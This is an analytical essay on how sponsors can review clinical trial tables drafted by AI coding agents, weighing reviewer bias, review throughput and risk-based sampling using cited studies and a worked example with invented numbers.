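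Reviewers also look harder when a result surprises them. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) reports an experiment in which applicants for research jobs completed a coding task. A simple mistake led some applicants to an expected result and others to an unexpected one, and those with the unexpected result were almost 20% more likely to find the mistake. The applicants were checking their own code, but the same bias could let errors through in a trial, where a headache rate of 6.3% surprises nobody and the team hopes for a hazard ratio that favours the drug. Sponsors should therefore decide how thoroughly to check each table before anyone sees the results.

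*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that people examined code just as closely, and for longer, when they thought an LLM had written it. However, 12 participants (37.5%) changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors from it and concentrated on style, although reviewers need to concentrate on logic to catch silent errors.

Working conditions also affect how well people catch AI errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports an experiment with puzzles in which a small payment and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty AI advice from 20% to 42%.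 Reviewers of trial tables seldom get such feedback, because usually nobody knows which errors they have missed.

None of these experiments had statistical programmers check a trial's tables against its statistical analysis plan. The nearest evidence is the PROVE study, in which biostatisticians found slightly less than half of the planted errors in a hurried check.

### When tables arrive faster than anyone can read them

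The agent's speed partly determines how hurried the checks are. Suppose a trial needs 240 tables and the agent drafts one every 10 minutes, or 48 in an eight-hour day. A programmer needs 40 minutes to check a table properly, by reading the code against the SAP and recomputing some of the cells, and so can check 12 a day.

After five days, the agent has finished, and the programmer has checked 60 tables. The other 180 will take 15 more working days. Four programmers could keep up with the agent, but only by checking tables full-time. By comparison, software developers spend 10 to 15% of their time reviewing code, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026). The estimate for checking tables also leaves out second checks of corrected tables. In open-source projects, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written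 code than for human-written code.

Now suppose that the sponsor has one programmer and wants the tables in five days. Twelve of them, or 5%, are wrong. A full check catches 80% of wrong tables, and a 10-minute check catches 40%. On average, the choices work out as follows:

| What the programmer does | Days | Wrong tables found | Wrong tables left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all 240 fully | 20 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
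| Spends 10 minutes on each | 5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Checks 60 random tables fully | 5 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Checks fully the 60 riskiest tables, which contain 9 of the 12 errors | 5 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

The numbers are invented, but a 5% error rate is not especially pessimistic. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), a test on European statistics, 18 of the 87 answers (21%) from programs that ran were wrong even under the best conditions.

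Concentrating on the risky tables is the best use of the five days here, but only because the ranking was good. If the 60 tables contained fewer than six of the 12 errors, the programmer would find more errors by looking briefly at every table.

### "People make mistakes too"

Human programmers also produce wrong tables, and no sponsor gives every output the same scrutiny. Holding agents to a standard that people have never met would be unreasonable. Hu and colleagues cite a large project that reran published economics and political science papers and found coding errors in 25% of them, not counting trivial ones such as wrong file paths. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, a 2026 study of open-source projects, found that accepted changes written by agents led to later bugs slightly less often than those written by people, though most of the differences were not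 statistically significant.

Cheng and Altman answer that an LLM can amplify mistakes because it very quickly produces polished work that is easy to trust but hard to verify. That is a good reason not to treat the two kinds of error as interchangeable, but it doesn't show that an agent's tables are worse than a person's once somebody has checked them. The open-source comparison can't show that they are better either, because developers had already rejected the changes they didn't like, and the agents may have had easier tasks.

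To settle the question for trials, sponsors would have to compare the errors that remain in human-written and agent-written tables after the same checks. Their quality-control records already show how often double programming finds a mistake in a person's work. They would also need these records for agents working on tables of similar difficulty, and an independent way to find the errors that the checks missed in both kinds of table.

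Focusing review on high-risk outputs requires evidence about where errors are likely. Reviewers can judge fairly easily which tables would do the most harm if they were wrong, but predicting where the errors will be is harder. The agent's own warnings are only a partial guide. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on computing tasks and found that they missed nearly four in ten of their wrong results, though they were right about 93% of the time when they reported an error. A warning from an agent, like one from an AI reviewer, is therefore worth following up, but the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that the result is correct.

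The sponsor also needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch. It could put 20 tables with known errors among the drafts, without telling the reviewers which ones, and remove them afterwards. If the reviewers find 16, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. The test would also give the reviewers feedback that the job normally lacks.

Finally, someone has to check a random sample of the tables that the ranking classed as low risk. In the example, three of the 180 unread tables are wrong. A sample of 20 has a 30% chance of including at least one of them, so an error-free sample from a single trial would be weak evidence that the ranking works. The sponsor would have to combine samples from many trials.
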